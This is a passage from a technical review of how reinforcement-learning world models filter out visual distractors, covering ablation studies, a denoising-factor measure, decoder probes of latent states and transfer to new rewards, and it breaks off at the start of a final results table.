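The Denoised MDP's score fell from 763 to 7 in the version without *z*. That version's *y* part can't predict a background that depends on actions, so the grids belong in *x*. The full version could in principle store them in *z*, but Hutson and colleagues didn't test it. DreamerPro, which groups images into clusters, can group them by grid as easily as by the cheetah's pose. TIA's standard deviation was larger than its mean, so its average doesn't represent a typical run.

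DrQ-v2, which has no prediction loss that modeling the grids could reduce, did better than every world model. It did better with the grids than with driving videos, while DreamerV3 did worse. This suggests that predictable distractors are a particular problem for world models, and are not simply harder for any agent to ignore.

Hopper Stand was much more difficult. PSP averaged 129 there, but with a standard deviation of 216, because only one of its three runs learned a successful policy. None of the twelve runs by the other four world models did.

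### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

PSP adds two things to DreamerV3: reconstruction weights derived from the policy, and a small network that discourages the encoder from storing the last action. Each pixel's weight reflects its effect on the policy's chosen action, averaged over an object to reduce noise. PSP adds the numbers in the action to get a single number *a*, and a pretrained segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into objects. For pixel *i* in segment *S*(*i*), the calculation is:

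$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{j \in S(i)} \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial o_j}\right|, \qquad W'_i = \frac{N\,W_i}{\sum_j W_j}, \qquad W''_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1$$

The second step rescales the weights so that they average 1 over all *N* pixels. The third mixes nine parts of these weights with one part of a uniform weight of 1. Suppose the cheetah covers 400 of the 4,096 pixels, with an average gradient of 10, and the rest of the image has an average gradient of 0.1. The final weights average about 8.5 for the cheetah and 0.18 for everything else, so an error on a cheetah pixel counts about 46 times as much as the same error elsewhere.

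If a pixel raises one joint's action and lowers another's by the same amount, adding up the action's numbers cancels the two effects and gives the pixel a weight of zero. Averaging over a segment helps only if other pixels in the segment have effects that don't cancel.

The second addition is an adversarial action head, which predicts the last action from the encoder's output. Training changes the encoder to make this prediction worse, which is the opposite of inverse dynamics. The encoder doesn't need to extract the action from the image because the dynamics network already receives it. With action-linked grids, this training discourages the encoder from representing the background.

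The policy weights depend on reward indirectly, because reward trains the policy, while the action head doesn't use reward. Hutson and colleagues' ablation on Cheetah Run therefore helps show how much of the gain depends on reward.

| Reconstruction weights | Averaged within segments | Action head | Action-linked grids | Plain background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | No | 158 ± 46 | 521 ± 136 |
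| Uniform | No | Yes | 324 ± 2 | 674 ± 51 |
| Policy | Yes | No | 231 ± 59 | 654 ± 44 |
| Policy | Yes | Yes | 383 ± 24 | 712 ± 32 |
| Policy | No | No | 379 ± 47 | 418 ± 53 |
| Policy | No | Yes | 188 ± 9 | 742 ± 80 |
| Value | No | No | 446 ± 127 | 382 ± 65 |

With the grids, the full method scored 225 points more than DreamerV3. The action head alone gained 166 points, about three quarters of that, without any reward-derived weights. Policy weights averaged within segments gained 73 points without the head. Much of the improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't require a new reward-derived signal, although every version still had DreamerV3's reward loss.

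But raw policy weights alone scored 379 in the same ablation, almost as much as the full method, so a signal derived from reward could also produce most of the gain. Adding the action head to those weights cut the score to 188. Because the components interact this strongly and each version was run only three times, we can't use the ablation to assign each component a fixed share of the gain.

Value weights, which measure each pixel's effect on the estimated value, gave the highest score with the grids but the lowest with a plain background, where raw policy weights also did badly. Hutson and colleagues suggest that when the background never changes, nothing in training teaches the agent to ignore it. Even a small change would then be unfamiliar and could have a large effect on the output, giving the background a high weight.

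The action head also suits this benchmark unusually well, because the grids reveal the last action. It should help much less if the grids depended only on elapsed time. PSP still beat DreamerV3 with driving videos, which don't depend on the action either, by 409 to 244 in Cheetah Run and by 418 to 174 in Hopper Stand. The policy weights may explain more of the improvement there, but Hutson and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation with videos.

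### The circular start

Policy weights depend on the policy, which depends on the world model. Suppose that early in training the policy reacts to a few grid squares and ignores the cheetah's rear leg. The leg gets a low weight, so the model reconstructs it badly. The latent state then contains little information about the leg, which makes it harder for the policy to learn to use that information, and the weight stays low.

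The uniform part of the weights limits this problem by giving every pixel a weight of at least 0.1. When Hutson and colleagues removed the uniform part, scores rose more slowly at the start of training. They also changed the task from Walker Run to Walker Stand after 1 million steps, with the grids still in the background, and the agent adapted quickly. But both tasks depend on the same body, so this doesn't test whether a model can start representing an object that was irrelevant to the first task.

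Calculating the weights also takes a lot of computation. In the researchers' implementation, training ran at 5 frames per second with the full method and 19 without its additions. They expect much of this extra computation to be avoidable.

### Eight lookalikes and a task query

In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a written query to select the relevant object. They took recorded trajectories from three tasks: moving a ball between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They made nine versions of each recording, with zero to eight moving lookalikes cut from other recordings, recoloured and added to the images. In the cube task, they placed whole arm-and-cube scenes side by side.

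All nine versions have the same actions, goal and target movement. This rules out differences in training data, which could have affected the results of most of the earlier experiments.

The ConfigWM model receives an image and a query such as "red ball". Its encoder learns to predict the features that a pretrained image network, DINOv2, produces for an image that contains the queried object and the rest of the task scene but no distractors. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a dynamics model by self-prediction. Neither training stage uses reward, and planning uses an image of the goal.

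They compared ConfigWM with DINOv2-WM, which has the same dynamics model but uses frozen DINOv2 features without a query, and with LeWM, which learns its own encoder. Each model was trained and tested with the same number of lookalikes. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over three evaluation seeds.

| Task | Lookalikes | LeWM | DINOv2-WM | ConfigWM | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
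| Two rooms | 0 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 30 |
| Two rooms | 8 | 41 | 53 | 94 | 30 |
| T-shaped block | 0 | 81 | 59 | 49 | 4 |
| T-shaped block | 8 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Cube | 0 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 53 |
| Cube | 8 | 53 | 53 | 68 | 53 |

With eight lookalike distractors, LeWM and DINOv2-WM did little or no better than random actions on the block and cube tasks, even though they had trained on such scenes. ConfigWM kept most of its success rate. But it was worse than LeWM at pushing the block in clean scenes, so its encoder may lose some detail that the task needs.

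Shen and colleagues then gave ConfigWM a query for the wrong object and changed nothing else. Averaged over the three tasks and one to eight lookalikes, success fell from 67.8 to 31.6 percent, close to the 29.1 percent for random actions. The same images can therefore produce a useful or nearly useless latent state depending on the query. The argument from two tasks that look the same applies here in practice, except that a query rather than reward provides the missing information.

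ConfigWM's advantage over DINOv2-WM comes partly from training its encoder on millions of pairs of cluttered and clean images. The test with wrong queries shows that the trained model depends on the query, but it doesn't rule out that another signal could have worked. The lookalikes don't follow the recorded actions, so a method based on actions might also identify the target, but the comparison didn't include AD3 or *CF-JEPA*. A stricter test would let the agent control several objects and make only one of them relevant to each task. Actions alone would then not identify the target, so the model would need a query, a goal or a reward.

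## Ablation studies: which training signal does the filtering

Agents that cope with a distracting background usually combine several training losses, so we can't tell from their scores which loss filters out the background. Two research groups ran ablations on such agents and got results that seem to conflict. In one study, the latent states collapsed when the agent stopped predicting reward. In the other, self-prediction filtered out noise well by itself, and adding reward prediction made little difference. The two studies also used different kinds of noise, and a simple linear theory suggests that this matters a great deal.

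### Removing one loss at a time

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, started with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, and added two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{P}(s_t, a_t) \big\rVert^2 + \big( r_t - \hat{R}(\hat{P}(s_t, a_t)) \big)^2$$

The network *P̂* predicts the next latent state, and *R̂* predicts the reward from that prediction. Errors in the critic's value estimates also train the encoder. The agent has no decoder and doesn't use its predictions for planning.

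The researchers used driving videos as the backgrounds for six control tasks and ran each version of the agent five times per task. The complete agent scored almost as well with videos as with plain backgrounds, and on average it beat both Dreamer and TIA. The researchers then changed one thing about the agent at a time.

| Change to the agent | Effect with video backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Remove reward prediction | Latent states collapse and scores fall |
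| Remove latent prediction | Slight drop, largest in Cartpole |
| Remove both predictions | Some learning remains |
| Predict reward with a linear network | Large drop, but no collapse |
| Predict the next state's value instead of its reward | Lower scores |
| Make latent prediction contrastive | Lower scores |
| Predict more steps ahead | Lower scores in all six tasks |
| Add reconstruction of the full image | Lower scores |

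An agent with neither prediction still learned something, so latent prediction must have caused the collapse. The loss above makes this easy. If the encoder halves every latent state and *P̂* halves its outputs to match, the first term falls to a quarter of its value, even though the future is no easier to predict. Training can continue this way until all images have nearly the same latent state. Reward prediction counteracts this, because a network can't predict different rewards from identical latent states and actions.

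Reward prediction therefore prevented collapse in this agent, and it may also have made the model represent the robot in preference to the traffic. Removing it eliminated both effects at once, so the fall in scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

The contrastive loss prevents collapse without using reward, so it helps separate reward's role in preventing collapse from its other effects. Tomar and colleagues found that an agent with this loss and no reward prediction did far worse than one that predicted reward. This suggests that reward did more than prevent collapse. However, an encoder can lower a contrastive loss by using the traffic in the video to distinguish images, so the loss may itself encourage the encoder to store the video.

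Reward also reached the encoder in every version, through the critic's value gradient. Tomar and colleagues suggest that this gradient is enough in clean scenes but too noisy under distraction, particularly early in training, when the value estimates are poor. The lower scores with value as the prediction target are consistent with this explanation.

The linear reward predictor shows how the reward signal can filter out too much. A deeper predictor can extract the reward from a latent state that also contains other information. With a linear predictor, the encoder has to do more of the extraction, and Tomar and colleagues suspect that it discards joint angles and speeds that the policy needs.

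They also found that random cropping filtered out distractions independently of either loss. Training on cropped images worked very well, but the robot was always near the centre, so cropping removed only background. On Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, the average normalised score with cropping was 0.34 in the standard view, 0.30 with the robot off-centre and 0.23 with the camera zoomed out. Training on flipped images, which keeps the whole background, gave 0.27, 0.29 and 0.23. The scores varied widely between runs, but cropping had no visible advantage once the camera view changed.

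### When rewards are rare

Reward prediction can prevent collapse only if the agent has seen different rewards. While every reward is zero, the reward predictor *R̂* can output zero for any latent state, so a collapsed representation satisfies the loss as easily as it satisfies a bisimulation metric without rewards.

Tomar and colleagues studied this case in Ball in Cup Catch, a sparse-reward task, with a video playing in the background. Adding a decoder that reconstructed only the task objects on a black background was enough for good performance. This result agrees with Segmentation Dreamer's success on sparse-reward tasks.

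On the six tasks with frequent rewards, this partial reconstruction also did better than full reconstruction, but it failed in Reacher Easy. The paper doesn't explain why. If the mask covered the arm but not the target, reconstruction would not have trained the model to represent the target.

Other experiments suggest that predictive losses help when reward provides little information. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), agents with a predictive auxiliary loss separated their latent states more than agents trained only on reward. The benefit of prediction disappeared as the environment became more random. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it helps retain information when the reward is uninformative.

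### Measuring the filtering directly

A high score is only indirect evidence that an encoder has removed the background. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the filtering directly, in a study covering 370 combinations of task and noise. In 230 of these, the agent received positions and speeds with added noise, and in the other 140 it received images. They compared five methods that train latent distances to match differences in behaviour: DBC, a normalised version of DBC, MICo, SimSR and RAP. The two baselines were SAC and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC.

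Their measure, the denoising factor, compares two average distances. For an observation *x* from the agent's experience, they create *x₊*, which has the same task state but different noise, and draw *x₋* at random from the agent's other observations. With φ for the encoder and *d* for distance between latent states,

$$\text{Pos} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\phi(x), \phi(x_+))\big], \qquad \text{Neg} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\phi(x), \phi(x_-))\big]$$

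$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

If changing the noise moves the latent state by 0.2 on average, while two random observations are 1 apart, the denoising factor is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. An encoder that ignores the noise and keeps the task state scores 1, while one that stores only independent noise scores about 0 because *x₊* and *x₋* are equally far from *x*.

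A denoising factor of 1 doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept everything the policy needs. An encoder that stored only the cheetah's height would also have a factor of 1, since height is the same in *x* and *x₊* and usually different in *x₋*. If every observation had the same latent state, both distances would be zero and the factor would be undefined. The denoising factor is therefore most useful alongside the agent's score.

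### An encoder that the agent doesn't use

The denoising factor also depends on the policy, which determines the states in the data. To compare losses more fairly, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder alongside a SAC agent. The agent collected all the data, choosing actions with its own encoder, and the second encoder learned from this data using only the losses under test. Where a loss needed a model of the next latent state, they trained that model separately, without passing gradients back to the encoder.

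On six tasks with noisy positions and speeds, the distance losses alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone generally removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved the denoising factor only a little, and adding a distance loss generally didn't improve it.

Removing self-prediction from SimSR, the best method on these kinds of inputs, also greatly reduced its performance. Tomar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their agent beat DBC's published scores without a distance loss. Part of the success of bisimulation methods may therefore come from the self-prediction that usually accompanies them.

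Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each latent state to a standard mean and spread, had a larger effect than some of the losses. The table shows Luo and colleagues' scores, averaged over the six tasks, for complete agents rather than separate encoders.

| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
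| DBC, normalised | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from less than half of SimSR's to about the same level. SimSR gained nothing from it, possibly because SimSR already rescales its latent states to a fixed length. If the comparison had not included layer normalisation, SimSR's lead over DeepMDP could easily have looked like evidence that its distance loss helps. On image tasks, all the encoders used layer normalisation by default, and removing it substantially lowered every method's performance.

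### Grayscale video as a test

Luo and colleagues also found that grayscale videos, the usual test for these methods, were not much harder than plain backgrounds for SAC and DeepMDP on average over 14 tasks. Individual tasks can be harder, as Cheetah Run was for DrQ-v2 in Hutson and colleagues' tests. But if an agent without any special filter does well on average, a good score with grayscale video is weak evidence that a filter works. Colour videos caused a much larger drop than grayscale ones when the test videos were new.

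Independent Gaussian noise in every pixel was the hardest image background for SAC and DeepMDP, but Fu and colleagues found that white noise harmed Dreamer much less than driving videos did. The noise levels and tasks differed, but the contrast fits the theory that a reconstruction loss rewards a model for storing predictable video. SAC and DeepMDP have no such loss, though random pixels can still obscure the robot.

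### Why noise that persists is harder

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, offer a theory that could explain much of the disagreement between the two ablation studies. They analysed linear networks that can store only *k* features of an environment. Under their assumptions, self-prediction tends towards the *k* patterns with the largest eigenvalues in the matrix of transition probabilities. When these eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, they measure how much of a pattern remains after one step, from none of it at 0 to all of it at 1.

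If the task and the background change independently, each eigenvalue of the whole system is a task eigenvalue multiplied by a background eigenvalue. Suppose the task has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and a slowly changing background has 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The products are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. An encoder with room for three features keeps those with the largest eigenvalues, which are a constant and two background patterns, so it learns nothing about the task.

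Independent noise has eigenvalues of 1, 0 and 0, because its current value doesn't help predict the next one. The products are then 1, 0.5 and four zeros, so an encoder with room for only two features keeps the task information. Persistence determines which features are kept here, as variance does in reverse water-filling.

Voelcker and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. If enough of the background patterns last longer than the task's patterns, the stored features contain no information about reward except its average.

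The noise in Luo and colleagues' tests of separate encoders was therefore the kind that self-prediction should filter most easily. But they formally describe a video background as a frame number that increases by one at each step, which makes it perfectly predictable. They didn't test the separate encoders with video, so their result doesn't show that self-prediction alone would remove a video background.

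Their noise was also easy to separate from the state because it consisted of extra numbers that a network could learn to ignore. When they mixed the state and the noise with a fixed random matrix, all seven agents' scores fell sharply as the noise grew stronger, although DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the others.

### Other reasons for the disagreement

The two studies also differed in how they protected self-prediction from collapse. Luo and colleagues took the target from a slowly changing copy of the encoder and blocked the gradient through it, which removes the direct incentive to shrink the target. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies blocking this gradient and training the predictor faster than the encoder as crucial to preventing collapse. Tomar and colleagues give a loss that doesn't block the gradient, so the collapse they observed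 may reflect this missing safeguard more than a need for reward.

Normalisation is a less convincing explanation. It helped the separate self-prediction encoder considerably, but Tomar and colleagues took their encoder's design from SAC-AE, an earlier agent that also used layer normalisation, according to Luo and colleagues.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the SAC agent learned from reward and collected all the data, so reward still influenced which states the separate encoder saw. Self-prediction worked there without a reward gradient, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work on data from an agent that had never received reward.

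### Self-prediction with structured distractors

Voelcker and colleagues also studied encoders trained on value errors and a prediction loss together. They prove that self-prediction allows a solution with no value error if reward depends on no more patterns than the encoder can store. Reconstruction rules out such a solution unless the patterns that matter for reward are among those it favours. This matches Tomar and colleagues' finding that full reconstruction hurt while latent prediction helped a little. But the theory assumes a fixed policy, and it shows only that a good solution exists, not that training will find it.

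Experiments tested these ideas on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per game. When value errors could train the encoder, self-prediction did better than predicting the next observation in three of the five games. With the value gradient blocked, observation prediction did much better than self-prediction, which failed to learn useful features in several games.

In Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, observation prediction did much better without the value gradient, which seems to have harmed the representation. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that features learned only from observed transitions may help more when reward is sparse.

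They then kept the value gradient and added two kinds of distractor to the games. With random pixels, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With two copies of the game Freeway, played with random actions unrelated to the agent's, no method had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

On 15 control tasks with positions and speeds as input, the structured distractor was a copy of the simulated humanoid, and agents clearly beat a random policy on only seven. Self-prediction led on three of those seven and fell behind on one, over ten runs per task. The failures on the other eight suggest that a value gradient, even combined with self-prediction, is often not enough to overcome a distractor with its own regular behaviour.

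Voelcker and colleagues found more benefit from self-prediction than Tomar and colleagues did, and suggest that it may help more with small observations than with complex images.

### Blocking gradients in DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025), the DreamerV3 paper, reports the best-known ablation in favour of reconstruction. The ablation kept all of the agent's predictors but changed which errors could train the latent state. One version blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction, and the other blocked the gradient from image reconstruction. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradient.

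The ablation didn't compare the same task with and without a distractor, so it can't show whether reward gradients become more important when one appears. Of the paper's eight groups of benchmarks, ProcGen comes closest to a test of distraction. It is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the paper describes it as having visual distractions.

Blocking the reconstruction gradient in DreamerV3 also removed a training signal without replacing it. *MuDreamer* blocked the gradient too, but added value and action prediction, and did well on clean control tasks. The DreamerV3 result therefore shows how much that agent relies on reconstruction, not that every world model needs it. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with observation prediction, and highlights three tasks on which the full agent beat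 versions missing one or the other.

### What survives of the three claims

The selection claim still holds, because Tomar and colleagues' agents did better when the decoder reconstructed only the task objects than when it reconstructed everything, even with the same kind of loss. Self-prediction can select the right content when the noise is independent, because that noise doesn't persist, but the theory predicts that it will often select the wrong content when the background persists.

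Reward does not always have to select what a world model represents. Luo and colleagues' separate encoder removed Gaussian noise without a reward loss, and a mask of the task objects worked in Ball in Cup Catch when reward was rare. Reward may still be needed when the distractor persists and the model has no mask, action signal or goal to identify what matters. Tomar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the collapse makes them hard to interpret.

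The claim that filtering requires a reward gradient also fails for Gaussian noise, since no reward or value errors reached the separate encoder. These ablations don't settle the claim for video, because Tomar and colleagues never blocked the value gradient and Luo and colleagues never trained a separate encoder on video. A direct test would use self-prediction with a blocked target gradient to train two encoders on the same recordings with video backgrounds, and let reward errors also train one of them. If both had the same denoising factor and supported equally good policies, the reward gradient would be unnecessary for video too.

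## Inspection and transfer studies: what the representations keep and lose

An encoder can have a perfect denoising factor and still lose the joint angles of a simulated cheetah. To find out what a latent state contains, researchers try to recover specific information from it, such as the image or the position of a limb. They can also give the agent a new task and check whether the representation learned on the old task contains the information needed for the new one.

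### Reading a latent state with decoders

A task score depends on the policy and its training data as well as on the encoder. An agent can score well without using the image, as the open-loop policies in Zhang, Wu and Pineau's tests did. It can also score badly despite a good latent state if the policy leads it into situations its training data didn't cover.

A probe tests the latent state directly. The researcher freezes the encoder φ and trains two new networks on its output. One network, ψ, tries to reproduce the image *o*. The other, *h*, tries to recover the true physical state *s*, such as joint angles and speeds, which the simulator provides. The two errors are

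$$E_{\text{image}} = \min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \psi(\phi(o)) - o \rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{state}} = \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(\phi(o)) - s \rVert^2$$

Suppose each physical quantity has a variance of 1. If the latent state contains no information about a quantity, a decoder can do no better than output the average, which gives an error of 1. An error of 0.1 means the decoder accounts for 90 percent of the variance. An encoder that filters out a background video should have a high image error and a low state error.

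A low decoding error shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. The error may also be high only because the decoder was too weak to extract the information. Because the state error averages over many quantities, it can be low even when the representation has lost one speed that the policy depends on.

### The DMC-VB recordings

In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) ran both probes on encoders trained with visual distractors. Their dataset covers Walker Walk, Cheetah Run, a walking humanoid, and seven mazes in which a four-legged "ant" must reach a green sphere. For each task, they trained an agent on the physical state for 2 million steps and saved its policy at several points. The "medium" policy is the first to reach 50 percent of the final reward, and the "expert" policy is the first to reach 95 percent. A "mixed" set combines eight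 policies saved on the way to 50 percent. The walking and running tasks also have recordings of random actions. Each set contains 1 million steps and includes the image and physical state for each one.

The walking and running tasks vary the background, camera and body colour, as in the Distracting Control Suite. The backgrounds are still pictures in the static setting and videos of falling objects in the dynamic one. The mazes vary the textures and colours of the floors and walls.

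Ortiz and colleagues compared five ways to get an encoder. Behavioural cloning trains the encoder and policy together to copy the recorded actions. The other four were inverse dynamics, an autoencoder, the pretrained image network DINO, and latent-forward training, which is self-prediction with a slowly changing copy of the encoder as the target. They froze each of these four encoders and then trained a policy on its output by behavioural cloning. The table shows the scores with expert recordings, averaged over 30 test episodes. The dynamic tests used distractors that the agents had not seen.

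| Encoder | Walker, plain | Walker, dynamic | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, dynamic | Humanoid, plain | Humanoid, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 948 | 913 | 861 | 329 | 587 | 82 |
| Inverse dynamics | 947 | 883 | 824 | 250 | 428 | 61 |
| Autoencoder | 932 | 294 | 543 | 228 | 57 | 13 |
| DINO | 594 | 33 | 254 | 120 | 36 | 9 |
| Latent-forward | 59 | 33 | 155 | 13 | 24 | 2 |

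### What the decoders recovered

With distractors present, the behavioural cloning and inverse dynamics encoders had the highest errors of the five in reproducing the image and the lowest in reproducing the physical state. Images decoded from these two lacked the background objects and the agent's colour. The autoencoder had the lowest image error, and the latent-forward encoder had the highest state error.

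The autoencoder kept more of the image and less of the body than the better encoders did, as the limited-capacity theory predicts. This is more direct evidence against reconstruction than Dreamer's low scores, because the autoencoder learned from the same recordings as the other encoders, so a bad policy can't have spoiled its training data.

The latent-forward encoder's failure is harder to explain. It scored only 59 in Walker with a plain background, so a persistent video can't be the main reason. Luo and colleagues' separate encoder, which also learned by self-prediction, filtered Gaussian noise well, so the details of the training setup probably matter a great deal.

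Even the better encoders lost a lot of information. A policy cloned from the physical state scored 890 in Cheetah and 780 with the humanoid, far above the scores from images with dynamic distractors. Ortiz and colleagues also trained an encoder to predict the physical state directly, but this gave no overall advantage. With the humanoid and a plain background, the resulting policy scored 116, compared with 587 for ordinary cloning. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting quantities such as speeds from images.

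The scores also depended on which policy produced the recordings. With dynamic distractors, cloning the medium policy earned 417 in Cheetah and 238 with the humanoid, while cloning the expert earned 329 and 82. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the medium recordings cover more situations, so the agent is less likely to end up in an unfamiliar one.

### How reward entered the recordings

None of the five methods trains the encoder on reward, but the recordings came from policies that were trained on reward. This matters most for behavioural cloning, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever the recorded policy responded to. In the mazes, for example, the expert's next step depends on where the sphere is, so storing the sphere's position makes the expert easier to copy.

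Inverse dynamics depends less on the recorded policy when the two images are one step apart, because the movement between them reveals much of the action. When Ortiz and colleagues increased the gap, performance approached that of behavioural cloning. The current action is harder to infer from a much later image, so inverse dynamics learns more from what the reward-trained policy usually does in that situation.

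The recorded policies also chose actions from the physical state, so they never reacted to the distractors, as the guarantees for inverse dynamics require. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested what happens when actions do depend on noise. They recorded movement through a maze in which each action combined a step towards a goal with a response to a noise signal. When the actions were 95 percent independent of the noise, an encoder trained by multi-step inverse dynamics stored little of the noise. It stored more as the actions depended more on the noise. An agent learning from images may react to the background early in training, so its own data could be less suitable for inverse dynamics than the DMC-VB recordings.

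*DMC-VB* shows that an encoder can filter out a distracting video without a reward gradient, but not that it could do so on data collected without using reward. The scores from random-action recordings can't show whether it could, because a policy that copies random actions does badly no matter what its encoder keeps. A better test would be to train the encoder on random-action recordings, freeze it, and train the policy on expert recordings.

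### Reusing an encoder when expert data are scarce

In a similar test, Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on the full set of mixed recordings, froze them, and then trained policies on only 20 expert episodes. These policies did better than policies trained from scratch on the same episodes, especially with distractors. Encoders trained with behavioural cloning and with inverse dynamics worked about equally well.

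Adding the mixed recordings to the policy's training data made performance worse because the policy also copied their mediocre actions. Clumsy movement can evidently help an encoder learn to represent the body, even though it is a poor example for the policy.

Another test used the mazes with the green sphere hidden. The encoder learned from 1 million steps in which an expert moved the ant between random start and goal positions. The policy then learned from ten recorded trips to a single fixed goal. Pretraining also helped in this test, and behavioural cloning produced a better encoder than inverse dynamics.

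The maze test is closer to a change of task, because the encoder trained on many goals before the policy had to reach one. But every goal was a place in the maze, so the ant's position mattered throughout. The test doesn't show what happens when a new task depends on something the encoder could ignore in the earlier tasks.

### Probing MuZero's model

Instead of decoding the latent states of MuZero, which trains without an image loss, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the model predicts the right total reward for a given sequence of actions. For a sequence of *h* actions, the error is

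$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k\Big|$$

where *r* is the reward the environment gives and *u* is the reward the model predicts. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. None of the games had added distractors.

The predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the policy that collected the training data. Errors were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also badly misjudged the policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model may fail to recognise a better policy. Training on a value-equivalence loss therefore did not make the models value-equivalent for policies in general.

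He and colleagues then let the planner search without guidance from MuZero's learned policy, and estimated the value of each position by taking random actions from there inside the model. With the real game rules, this search worked in Cart Pole. With the learned model, the search did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the policy's guidance helped, partly because it kept the search close to actions for which the model was more accurate.

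These results raise concerns about transfer, since a new reward usually requires actions that the old policy rarely took. But they don't show that training on reward caused the errors. A model trained to reconstruct images from the same narrow data might also fail on unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues expect that richer training signals could help models generalise better when data is scarce, but they didn't test this.

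*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded images from MuZero's latent states. The latent states became less accurate over longer simulations and were more accurate in board games than in Atari games. However, the study added image reconstruction to MuZero's training instead of probing a finished model, so the decoded images can't show what MuZero would have kept without image reconstruction.

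### When the background becomes the goal

Choosing what a representation keeps based on one reward can remove information that the next task needs. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a charger at the right end. In each episode, a ball lies at the left or right end with equal probability. The episode finishes when the robot reaches either end.

In the original task, the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. The ball affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement, so under an exact bisimulation metric, the distance between two images that differ only in the ball's position is zero. The encoder can give both images the same latent state, and the robot can still reach the charger every time.

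Now suppose the reward is for reaching the ball instead. If the encoder stays frozen, the robot has no information about which end the ball is at. Going left and going right each have an expected reward of 0.5, and further policy training cannot improve on that. One more bit in the latent state, recording the ball's location, would let the robot succeed every time.

If the encoder can change, training on the new reward can make it represent the ball. This training can use old images relabeled with the new rewards, but old latent states don't help because the ball is already missing from them.

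An encoder trained on inverse dynamics could also drop the ball, because the robot never moves it. A reconstruction loss would encourage the encoder to keep the ball if it has enough capacity. The risk therefore comes from discarding information before the future tasks are known, whether reward or another signal determines what is kept.

### Changing the reward in experiments

Bastankhah and colleagues changed only the reward in a two-dimensional maze and measured what information DBC, the bisimulation method, kept. The encoder represented both coordinates when the reward was based on the distance to a fixed point, but became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate when the reward was based only on the horizontal one. They didn't then train an agent on a new reward, so the experiment shows that information was lost but not how much the loss would reduce the agent's return.

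Training with reward didn't remove all the irrelevant content. The DBC encoder became much more sensitive to added noise that changed slowly than to independent noise. Bastankhah and colleagues found that DBC's transition model had learned to predict the slowly changing noise, so observations with the same task state kept different representations.

The comparison method learns from empowerment instead of reward. The agent practises many skills that lead to distinguishable outcomes, and its encoder helps identify which skill it used. A linear probe recovered both maze coordinates almost perfectly, despite five added noise dimensions. Policies trained for reward on the frozen encoder also did better than those trained on the raw noisy observations.

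Their theory gives conditions under which such an encoder is sufficient for any reward that depends on things the agent controls or on things that affect how the things it controls change. The ball in the corridor is neither, so this method could also discard it.

Changing the reward does little harm if the new reward depends on much the same things as the old one. For example, a DBC encoder trained on Walker Walk and then frozen still supported new policies for Walker Stand and Walker Run.

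Training on many rewards is another way to reduce the risk. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argues that values for a rich enough set of goals uniquely determine the environment, whereas values learned for particular rewards don't. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces a single reward with many goals and argues that the resulting representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state.

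Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, tested models on rewards they had not trained on. They used positions and speeds from four control tasks, mixed with 64 slowly changing numbers that the actions didn't affect. One model learned to predict values from 32 random rewards. Another trained without reward and predicted only how the outcomes of different actions differ. A third, also trained without reward, was a full world model with the same network design as the second. The table shows how often each model picked the best first action for 16 new rewards.

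| Task | Values, 32 rewards | Action differences, no reward | Full world model, no reward | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
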